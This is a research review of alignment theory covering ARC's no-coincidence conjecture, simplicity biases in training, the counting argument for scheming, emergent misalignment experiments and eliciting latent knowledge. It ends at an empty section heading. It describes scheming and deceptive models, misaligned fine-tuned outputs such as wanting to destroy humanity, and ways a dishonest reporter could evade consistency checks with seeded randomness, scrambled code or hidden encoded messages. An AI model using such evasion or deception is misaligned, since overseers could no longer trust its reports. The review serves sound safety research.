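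Hilton and colleagues had worked for about six months and were about to publish when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which they verified in Lean. It disproves a statement closely related to the main conjecture and makes the conjecture itself very likely false. They have stopped prioritizing this line of research but count the result as only a small reason to doubt the original principle.

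ARC's return to its original principle is reasonable, since ARC had stated it before the stronger conjecture failed. But ARC has replaced a statement that a computer-checked proof could refute with one that depends on an undefined word. Defenders of honest reporting could retreat in the same way, excluding small models after one failure and a particular architecture after the next. Each exclusion might be justified, but the narrower conjecture would still need new tests, and somebody would have to check that the guarantee follows from it, as Bellare and Palacio did when they replaced KEA2 with KEA3.

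### The no-coincidence conjecture

In 2023, ARC also formulated one of the most exact conjectures in alignment research. It concerns whether explanations of circuits exist, not which solutions training finds, so it is not about inductive bias. The forum version of *a computational no coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as "partly load-bearing" for belief in ARC's whole agenda.

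The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this formal for reversible circuits, in which every gate sends different inputs to different outputs. A circuit C takes in 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P(C) if no input ending in n zeros leads to an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end this way. If C shuffled its inputs at random, each would have a chance of about 2^(-n) of producing such an output, so the chance that none of them does is

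(1 − 2^(-n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(-2^n)

With n = 10, that is about 10^(-445). Some circuits still have the property, such as one that flips every bit, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time verification algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C that makes V accept
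- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists

The advice string serves as an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations of neural networks that an algorithm could use, even if no person could understand them, to estimate the risk of rare failures or to notice when a network produces an output by an unusual mechanism. This plan depends on such explanations existing. If the conjecture is false, ARC would like to know, and may change direction.

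If the figure were 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that whenever a problem's yes answers have short proofs, its no answers do too. Most complexity theorists think this is false, as does ARC. At 99%, V only has to detect something unusual that could give a circuit the property, not decide whether the circuit has it. A follow-up post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, proves that with a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

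An earlier version was about circuits that always output 1. ARC dropped it partly because V could succeed by running the circuit on a few random inputs, without any explanation.

To refute the current version, someone would have to prove that every possible V fails. One strange circuit is not enough, because it is easy to write a V that recognizes it. An explicit infinite family of circuits would also not be enough if it came with a proof that they all have the property, since V could accept that proof as the explanation. ARC conceded this in the comments on *a computational no coincidence principle*, but added that an indirect argument might still work. If NP = coNP and the property is as rare as it seems, a suitable V exists, so an unconditional disproof would also show that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP. A refutation that assumes a standard hardness conjecture, as the refutation of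 KEA2 did, seems more realistic. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, can be neither proved nor disproved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Although the conjecture is stated exactly, it is not falsifiable in the cryptographers' sense, because no efficient challenger could check that a critic had refuted it.

There is little evidence so far. In the comments on *a computational no coincidence principle*, ARC reports that when it sampled small circuits with the property, the reason was obvious at a glance, but this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. ARC also acknowledges that many theoretical computer scientists expect the conjecture to be false. Aaronson, one of the skeptics, suspects that circuits with such a property would typically have it for an inscrutable reason.

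Random circuits may also differ from neural networks in ways that matter. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) show that a very wide random network behaves like a random function exactly when each neuron's activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. The tanh function meets this condition, but the common ReLU function does not unless it is shifted. They state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks, in which the surprising property is that no input makes all the outputs negative. They take no position on whether this version is true.

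Their statement of the conjecture is exact enough for simple arithmetic to show a slip in it. It allows 2^n inputs and n outputs, so each input has a chance of about 2^(-n) of making every output negative. A fraction (1 − 2^(-n))^(2^n) of networks, or about 37%, therefore have no such input. The statement requires V to accept an explanation for all of those networks but none for 99% of all networks, which is impossible. Aaronson describes the conjecture with inputs of 2n bits, which makes the property as rare as it is for circuits.

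## Which solutions neural network training prefers

Training favors simple solutions, at least in small networks. But a solution can be simple in one sense and not in another.

### Four kinds of simplicity

A solution may have a short description, run in few steps, or need only small weights. It may also have a large volume, which means that many settings of the weights produce it and a random setting has a good chance of doing so.

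The solution with the shortest description is often not the fastest. A program of a few lines can calculate the first million digits of π, but it takes a while to reach the millionth. A table of the digits gives the answer at once but takes more than three million bits to write down.

The same conflict comes up in Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, which compares a model that has the intended goal with a deceptive one that has some other long-term goal and behaves well only to get through training. A bias toward speed would count against the deceptive model, which needs more computation because it has to infer what its trainers want whenever it acts. A bias toward short descriptions might not, because the deceptive model can make this inference from knowledge of the world that both models need anyway, so it doesn't need a longer description.

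The size of a network's weights is a limited guide to what the network does. In a network of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 does not change the network's outputs.

### Measurements on small networks

The early evidence concerns volume and description length, which are closely related. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations of input values, and therefore 2^128 possible functions. They set the weights at random up to 10 billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

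If all functions were equally likely, probably none would have appeared twice. Instead, the curve that fits their counts gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and it implies that probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of their 128 outputs. This agrees with a bound from information theory:

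P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its approximate description length, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, the bound has the same form as the 2^(-length) prior. The bound gives the form a bias would take but doesn't prove that networks have one. The evidence that they do comes from the counts.

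The preference for simple functions found in networks with random weights may not explain why trained networks generalize. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by varying the strength of the preference. In networks that use the tanh function, a wider spread of random starting weights weakens it. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, then tested them on the other 64. About 2^64 functions fit the training half, and picking one of those at random does no better on the test half than guessing. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones when the target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

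The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each one shrinks like 2^(-K), so the two effects cancel and no level of complexity dominates. In the weakly biased network, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that the network overfitted.

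Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights in small steps to reduce the loss. Mingard and colleagues also found that it reaches each function about as often as one would by sampling weights at random and keeping only the settings that fit the data. This makes the 2^(-length) prior a reasonable first approximation for small networks trained from scratch. Nobody has a compression score for honesty, though, and the prior is much harder to justify for a large language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text.

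### When the less accurate solution wins

These experiments compared functions that fit the training data perfectly. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, also covers solutions that fit unequally well. *You Are What You Eat* applies it to a simple, misaligned solution u and a complex, aligned solution v, where v has the lower loss. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner's odds between them are roughly

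log [P(u) / P(v)] ≈ (λ_v − λ_u) × log n − (L_u − L_v) × n

L is the average loss per example. λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. It is lower in a broad basin, where many nearby settings of the weights give almost as low a loss.

Suppose the λ values differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01. The simple solution is then more probable until n reaches about 9,100. Beyond that, the accurate one is more probable, because n grows much faster than log n. So even if the aligned solution fits the training data best, a learner with too few examples may settle on a cruder version.

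When the two solutions have identical loss, as an honest reporter and a human simulator do on perfectly labeled scenes, the last term disappears and the odds become n^(λ_v − λ_u). Under the 2^(-length) prior, more data of the same kind leave the odds unchanged, but here they increase the odds, because each new example narrows the range of weights that still fit and so makes the solution that needs more precise weights less likely. If the human simulator had the broader basin, collecting more ordinary labels would make it even more likely.

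The theory describes Bayesian learning, and gradient descent may behave differently. *You Are What You Eat* cites one encouraging comparison, in which transformers (the kind of network behind language models) learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. Training first approached a simple solution that worked on new problems, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training problems. The theory predicts this order, although most people would want the simple solution in this case.

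### The counting argument

The balance between how many solutions there are and how probable each one is also matters for scheming. A scheming model behaves well in training because this will help it gain power later for goals of its own. Joe Carlsmith set out an argument that training would produce such models, which Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote in order to attack it. In outline:

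1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward.
3. So more of the possible models that get high reward are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training should therefore be expected to select a schemer.

Premise 2 assumes that scheming would help a model achieve its goals, so a model with nearly any long-term goal has a reason to behave well for now. Carlsmith puts more weight on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it.

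Hubinger makes a similar argument in terms of bits. Any capable model needs knowledge of the world and some way of planning, so models differ in description length mainly because of their goals. Specifying everything the trainers want takes many more bits than specifying "gold coins".

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn addition. There are 100 million addition problems that pair two numbers of up to four digits, and 19,999 possible sums. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a network on 992 of these problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong. A counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail on new problems, but such networks do generalize.

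Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced such networks by rewarding them for failing on held-out data. The networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on a test where guessing scores 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though these bad solutions lay close by. Belrose and Pope conclude that it is wrong to treat all the possible outcomes of training as equally likely. They also doubt that a model would store a goal separately from the rest of its behavior, which is an assumption of the bit-counting version. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

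The addition example defeats the step from 3 to 4. But commenters on the essay pointed out that one can count settings of the weights, or strings of bits, instead of functions. Simple functions are then counted far more times than complex ones, and the argument no longer predicts that networks fail at addition. It might still favor schemers if many goals take fewer bits to specify than the intended one.

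The success of deep learning is also weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. The addition problems held back for testing are the same kind as those used in training, and a network that has only memorized its training problems will fail them, but a schemer would pass. Putting the probability of scheming as low as 0.1% therefore seems much too confident. The counting argument doesn't justify a high figure either, because nobody has estimated the total probability of schemers under anything like the bias measured in small networks. A May 2026 restatement of the argument, *counting arguments in ai safety*, includes the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Experiments have to settle whether training provides such a reason.

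### Narrow and broad solutions to the same data

The most direct experiments train a network on data that two known solutions both fit, then test which one it learned. Hubinger describes a classifier trained to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. Swapping the colors always shows that it has learned color rather than shape. The comments on Belrose and Pope's essay give another example, in which a game-playing agent was trained to fetch a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. A few examples that distinguish the two solutions can therefore be enough, provided someone can produce them.

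The best-known case in language models is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. According to Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) existing models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws in the answers. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. The misaligned answers included misogyny and a wish to destroy humanity. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as educational.

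A model could fit these data with a narrow solution, writing insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, or with a broad one, becoming malicious in general. The exact percentages deserve some caution, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test prompts changes the measured rate substantially. But the broad solution appears with many kinds of training data. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got it by training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

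Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, where the model receives only a score for each answer. A score carries far less information than a written example, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions directly and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Efficiency is roughly how much a weight change of a given size lowers the loss, and stability is how well the solution survives small disturbances to the weights. These measures are closely related to small weights and large volume, so the general solution seems to be the simpler one in both of those senses.

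Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer training toward a better-behaved solution by varying the schedule that sets the size of training steps over time. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, the better a model fit the narrow data, the more broadly it misbehaved.

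All of those runs used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Drake and Eberstadt found a different result when they trained every weight. A general-purpose Qwen2.5 model of the same size gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after low-rank training on the insecure code, and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They explain the broad solution as a shortcut that reduces the loss when the method can make only limited changes, and that becomes unnecessary when every weight can change. However, full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice still produced broad misbehavior in more than 20% of answers. The experiments cover one model family, and some of them rest on a single training run.

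### Changing the prompt changes the lesson

Developers can also influence which solution a model learns by rewording the training prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the answers to short math problems into Spanish and capital letters. GPT-4.1 learned both traits when fine-tuned on these answers. When they included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often in capitals.

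The same method works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misbehavior on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. Drake and Eberstadt found that such a prompt cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0% in their setup.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad behavior unsurprising to the model. A model that already predicts insecure code from an evil assistant needs little change to fit the training data, so training puts less pressure on it to change its behavior elsewhere. A control prompt with similar wording but no mention of flawed code had no such effect. In another test, an instruction that depended on an invented fact worked only after they had trained the model on that fact. Their account would explain why insecure code presented as educational did no harm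 in the original experiment.

Test prompts such as "You write insecure code" could still elicit broad misbehavior from the inoculated models, even though that prompt did not appear in training and asks only for bad code. The models may therefore still have the broad solution, tied to a narrower set of prompts. Tests that used only ordinary questions would miss it.

### Simple for which model?

Researchers disagree about why the broad solution is easy to learn. Many think that fine-tuning strengthens a character, or persona, that the model already represents. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature associated with toxic characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models less so. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar features in four open models to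 web text about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds the persona in the model before any harmful fine-tuning, and argues that this is why the broad solution is easy to learn.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. After fine-tuning, models gave worse answers to prompts closer to the data, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the layer of each network that correlated best, but the pattern held across many layers. Models that were only told to be evil showed no such trend. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average,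 even though the content stayed the same.

An experiment by Drake and Eberstadt is also hard to explain with a single evil persona. They steered a model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, and its rate of broad misbehavior rose from about 24% to about 50%. The persona probably explains part of the effect, particularly for insecure code, but unlike the persona alone, a question's distance from the training data predicts whether it will be affected.

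On either account, what a fine-tuned model learns depends on what it represented beforehand. The relevant measure of simplicity is then how much the existing model has to change, and the complexity of the behavior described from scratch may predict this poorly. For a model trained on thousands of stories about villains, becoming a villain may be a smaller change than learning to write insecure code while remaining decent in every other respect, because the latter requires an exception.

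This undercuts any general claim that the intended solution is the simple one. Whether the claim is true depends on the starting model, the training method and the form of the data, since changing the method or the prompts was enough to change which solution training produced. It may well hold in particular cases. Broad generalization can also help developers, and Wang and colleagues needed only about 200 harmless examples to undo the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But the starting model could make honest reporting harder to achieve, because language models first learn to predict what people write and may need very little further change to answer as a human would.

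## The conjecture that honest reporting is simpler than imitating human judgment

In 2021, Paul Christiano of ARC described a common hope in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. A company trains an AI system to make money and to answer questions about the world, but the question-answering training uses only questions that people can answer reliably. If the system later buys a stock because it expects a merger, the company hopes the system will mention the merger when asked what is going on.

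Christiano calls honest answering the intended policy. The hope is that training will find it because there is some simple way to translate the system's model of the world into ordinary language. The alternative is the instrumental policy, which answers well only because that lowers the training loss. Imitating human answers is one version of this policy. Changing the loss function might only produce another version, because a system could learn to game the new loss too, and its answers would go wrong wherever people can't tell good answers from bad.

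Christiano had been discussing alignment with machine learning researchers for seven years, and his impression was that many of the optimists expected some method like this to work. Many alignment researchers were very skeptical. He disagreed with the skeptics mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest case in which such an approach fails before concluding that the problem was hard.

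One worry is that imitation may be simpler than honesty if a system already contains a model of people. In *A problem and three ideas*, also from 2021, Christiano imagines a world model of a trillion bits. An honest answerer needs another 10,000 bits to connect this model to language, while an imitator needs only 1,000 because the people in the model already know how to talk. The numbers are illustrative, but under the 2^(-length) prior, this 9,000-bit gap would make imitation 2^9000 times as probable as honesty, even though it is less than a hundred-millionth of the whole system.

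Christiano's proposed remedy is to offset the bits needed to describe the honest answerer by using it to help specify the world model. The learner first specifies both answerers and the half of the world model that leaves out people, which takes half a trillion plus 11,000 bits. It then fills in the other half, rejecting any version in which the two answerers disagree on the training questions. If only one version in 2^10,000 passes, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is then a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for imitation alone, so even if the remedy worked, it would only cancel the imitator's advantage in simplicity.

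In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published that December, Christiano and colleagues considered a harder case, in which imitation may be simpler even for a reporter that has to build its model of people from scratch.

### What each reporter has to contain

In the diamond vault example, an AI system searches through possible plans and carries out the one whose predicted camera footage looks best to people. Some plans protect the diamond, while others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera. If people could question a direct translator, they would learn which plans only make the diamond look safe. A human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe under those plans too, so the search could easily choose one.

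Christiano and colleagues assume that both the predictor and people reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by probabilities. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A direct translator searches these points for the diamond and reports which human category its location belongs to. Like a dictionary, it has an entry for each human concept.

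The argument that honesty is simpler is that a human simulator, to draw a person's conclusions from the actions and the predicted footage, must contain the human concepts, all the relationships between them, and a method of inference. Trainers could strengthen this argument by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is. The honest reporter's dictionary would then need only a few entries, while the simulator would still need most of the human model.

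Christiano gives a more formal comparison in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*:

honest answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | ω)))

human answer = Answer(q, P(s | ω))

Here q is the question and ω is the footage. P′ gives the AI's probabilities for possible histories of the world, s′, and P gives a person's probabilities for histories in human terms, s. The function c converts the AI's histories into human ones. The honest answer requires c, and the human answer requires the human world model, so which answer is simpler depends on which of these takes more bits to specify.

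Christiano feared that c would take longer to describe than the human model. People may have arrived at their world model by roughly searching for a simple one that predicts well, which would give it a short description, but nothing similar keeps c short. He also wrote, however, that the argument "just doesn't feel that solid". For instance, specifying c already provides a good deal of information about the human model, so some of the length added by c might be saved when describing that model.

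### How a larger predictor reverses the comparison

The length of the human simulator depends on the human model and doesn't grow with the predictor. The direct translator may have to grow, because if the predictor works with atoms, or with the fields that make up atoms, even "how many people are in the room?" could require a long definition.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few fixed rules. The inhabitants of their imaginary world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. From these counts they infer objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. The predictor tracks every cell, so a direct translator has to know exactly which pattern of cells makes up each kind of object.

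The pattern of a five-cell object is easy to describe. Describing a million cells in no regular arrangement would take about a million bits, while the inhabitants' rule, that the object moves diagonally at a steady speed, would hardly get longer. For large enough objects, the human simulator is therefore the simpler reporter.

This counterexample comes from ARC's method of research, in which one researcher, the builder, proposes a training method and another, the breaker, looks for a possible situation in which it fails. A training method fails this test even if the situation is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues admit that their physics example isn't particularly realistic and that the physical world has only finite complexity. The counterexample therefore undermines the claim that honesty is simpler for every predictor, but it doesn't show how large a real network would have to be before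 the simulator became shorter. If AI systems mostly learn human concepts, that might never happen.

Better labels don't solve the problem either. One person could tamper with the vault in a way that fools other people, then label the scene truthfully. Suppose a person might think of 100 software flaws, and the tamperer uses number 9 while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this scene wrong, but one that imitates someone who checks all 100 gets it right. That second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a reporter could then imitate those better-informed people. Christiano and colleagues conclude that trainers also need some penalty that favors the direct translator.

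### Penalties on more than length

Trainers might penalize computation time. The predictor has already computed what happened, so a direct translator can look up the result, whereas a human simulator has to reason from the footage for every question. But looking up results in a predictor with 10^13 variables might take longer than simulating human reasoning about the training scenes. Harder scenes would help only if they slowed the simulator more than the translator, and an encrypted message, for example, might be too hard for both. Christiano and colleagues still considered this approach more promising than penalizing length, because they could not rule out a set of training questions that would make honesty the faster strategy.

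Another idea is to penalize reporters that rely on values the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the final footage, which the predictor computes last, while the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the diamond is gone. A bad reporter can get around this by answering as soon as the predictor has computed either where the diamond is or what people will believe. For example, a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond in place, then steal it only if nobody can find out. The predictor can compute that people will think the diamond is safe before it computes whether the diamond is stolen, so the reporter says that the diamond is safe.

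Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing reporters that work with many different predictors. A direct translator might detect the diamond by checking whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with most other predictors. A human simulator works with any predictor that represents the footage in the same way. But it can avoid the penalty by testing for the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it finds a different one. This test takes few bits if the expected predictor has a short description. A physics simulation might have a short description even if it tracks a vast number of atoms, because all the atoms obey the same laws.

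A fourth penalty is for strange patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault stops a robbery 1% of the time. Repeatedly accessing one location in memory looks harmless but has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera so that the diamond appears safe. People don't know this and put the chance at 1%. When the system takes this action, the diamond appears safe about half the time.

People consider a successful defense and a corrupted camera equally likely, so whenever the diamond appears safe, the human simulator divides the probability evenly between them. Overall, it reports each about 25% of the time but almost never both together, though two unrelated events that common would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports a corrupted camera 49% of the time, a successful defense 1% of the time, and both about 0.5% of the time, as chance would predict. People could penalize the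 simulator for reporting both together less often than chance would predict, even without knowing about the memory fault.

A bad reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them to remove such patterns. To do so, it would have to know where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times would reveal this but take a lot of computation, and a model only twice the size of the human model might be enough. If the predictor is 10^12 times the size of the human model, using that smaller model would still take much less computation than direct translation. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check might still give honesty a large advantage.

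### Counterexamples from the 2022 prize contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals and received 197. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions. A proposal won a prize if it got past all the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. ARC then found new counterexamples that defeated the winning proposals, though some of these needed more pessimistic assumptions.

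Several entrants noticed that two scenes can have identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator answers the same way for both, so the entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can use that state to seed random choices. If a person who saw the footage would give theft a 2% chance, the reporter announces a theft in a random 2% of such scenes. Its answers then vary as required, but are unrelated to which scenes contain thefts.

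Other entrants proposed detecting human simulators by testing whether another program could easily adapt them to predict people's behavior. A simulator with scrambled code would evade this test. It would be longer than a plain simulator but could still be shorter than a direct translator.

The most common kind of prizewinning proposal rewarded a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system, for instance to guess the predictor's internal values. A reporter could send that information in code, most simply through the wording of its answers. If trainers prevent this, the reporter can still encode it in made-up details that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Asking only relevant questions helps, but whenever tampering is possible, there are also many relevant details that people can't determine from the footage, and the reporter could use those instead.

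Sam Marks won a prize for proposing a continuity requirement, under which similar situations should get similar answers. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a fake picture of the room, a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator describes the ninth and tenth attempts in much the same way, while the human simulator suddenly changes its answer. Penalizing such jumps requires a measure of how similar two situations are, and the obvious one is the distance between the predictor's internal states. But if the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes the state while greatly changing what it represents, so the direct translator's answers would jump and be penalized too.

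Another proposal is to train a series of increasingly powerful predictors and require each reporter to differ only slightly from the one before. This resembles a hope, shared by many machine learning researchers, that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because small updates are enough to preserve honesty. The proposal runs into difficulty when a predictor starts to use a fundamentally new way of predicting, even if it relies on the new method very little at first. A direct translator then needs a whole new set of translations, and it may be simpler to use human simulation for the new part. The resulting reporter would be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

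Most of these counterexamples assume that human simulation is much simpler than direct translation. Only then can a human simulator add scrambled code or a secret message and still be simpler than a direct translator. If the two were about equally complex, the additions could make the simulator more complex than the translator, and several of the penalties might work. So the case against the penalties depends heavily on the original counterexample, in which the translator grows with the predictor and the simulator does not.

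### What labeling errors cost

Two predictable labeling mistakes can cancel a 10-bit lead for the direct translator, but the cost of each depends on how much noise the reporters allow for. If each reporter gives its own answer a probability of 99% and leaves 1% for noise, a mistake that only the human simulator foresees favors it by

log2(0.99 / 0.01) = log2(99) ≈ 6.6 bits

Allowing for more label noise reduces the penalty for each labeling mistake. At a noise rate of one in a million, the penalty is about 20 bits, so a single mistake overcomes the 10-bit lead. At 10% noise, it is about 3.2 bits, so it takes four mistakes. But allowing for more noise also makes correct labels weaker evidence against other bad reporters.

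The number of labeling mistakes matters, not their rate. Two mistakes in a million labels would be very careful work, but they would still reverse a 10-bit lead. If the translator were 9,000 bits shorter, it could withstand 1,357 mistakes. This is why *A problem and three ideas* warns that even a small advantage in fitting the labels will dominate in a large enough dataset. An argument for the conjecture therefore needs to show that honest reporting is simpler by a wide margin.

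Only mistakes that the simulator predicts and the translator contradicts count in this calculation. Random mistakes hurt both reporters equally. If a chair is hidden from view and the predictor hasn't detected it either, both reporters will leave it out.

Even when the person's answers are correct, training can favor the simulator over the translator. A comment on *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and that predicting a person's wording takes a fairly good understanding of how they think. If four wordings are equally likely and the simulator always predicts the right one, it gains up to 2 bits per question over a translator that picks one at random. At 2 bits each, five questions would cancel a 10-bit lead the translator had from being simpler, although a translator could probably learn some of a person's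 style.

In reply, Christiano suggests penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative, which would remove most of the reward for copying someone's wording. Christiano and colleagues add that an AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, so that people leave out doubtful questions. Trainers could also look for the few labels that most strongly push the reporter toward human simulation, and check or discard them. A learner that needs fewer labels would also help, since 10,000 labels contain fewer mistakes than a billion.

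Christiano and colleagues treat labeling errors as a secondary problem. They argue that a training method that favored honesty on perfect labels would also tolerate some mistakes, and that nobody can say how many until such a method is found. They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who seems to regard errors in the data as the main obstacle for very powerful systems. Leaving labeling errors for later is sensible, but the calculation shows how little a slight preference for honesty would achieve.

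### The odds, and doubts about the framing

In December 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem has a solution that works in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. He and his colleagues did not all agree on these odds. The odds are for a solution of any kind, and are little evidence of how ordinary training would turn out.

If Christiano and colleagues were suddenly given a powerful AI system, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. One honest reporter would then be enough to catch a problem, which is a much weaker requirement than making honesty the usual result of training. However, they expect this to fail for large models that do their own learning or planning.

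*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* argues that the main problem is a reporter that works out answers for itself instead of reading them from the predictor. Such a reporter might be trying to answer correctly, but it has learned only from questions people can answer and so lacks the ability to go much further. Imitating a person is only one of many ways it could reason. The essay also objects to the common description "human simulator" because it suggests a system that wants to look good to people.

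This seems right for perfectly labeled data. It also makes the conjecture harder to defend, because showing that the translator is shorter than the human simulator doesn't address the other reporters that reason for themselves. But when the labels contain predictable human mistakes, training does specifically reward modeling people, as the essay partly acknowledges.

It is also unclear what the predictor "knows". Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition and rely on clear cases. For example, if a predictor forecasts the footage correctly only because it has represented the theft, they count it as knowing about the theft. This is enough to find counterexamples, but proving that a reporter is honest would require a definition. Christiano and colleagues also warn that when human concepts correspond to very complicated functions of the predictor's internal values, a reporter can easily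 invent the structure researchers are looking for.

### What a test would have to measure

The conjecture is probably false if it has to hold for every possible predictor, given the Game of Life example, but it remains open for the predictors that some particular training recipe produces. The measure of simplicity isn't settled either. Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the squared weights in their sample code, which they say is probably not the most realistic choice.

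The Game of Life would work as well as a simulated vault for tests. The labelers could be limited to the block counts, and the rules take only a few lines, so a third party could easily generate new scenes and check a published reporter. The Alignment Research Center doubts that the results would carry over to the real world, because a reporter might translate honestly only in simulation, and nobody knows how to build simulations varied and realistic enough to make the results carry over.

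The conjecture is also hard to test at small scale, because even the main counterexample implies that direct translators are simpler when the predictor is small. If 95 out of 100 reporters trained on small predictors turned out to be honest, that result would fit both the conjecture and the objection to it. A failure to produce honest reporters would be more informative, because small predictors should be the easy case.

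A better experiment would be to enlarge the predictor in steps and record the length of the shortest direct translator found at each size. If that length levels off well below the length of the best human simulator, the conjecture has some support beyond the sizes tested. If it keeps growing, researchers could estimate the predictor size at which the simulator becomes simpler.

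## Proofs that behavior alone cannot select honesty or values

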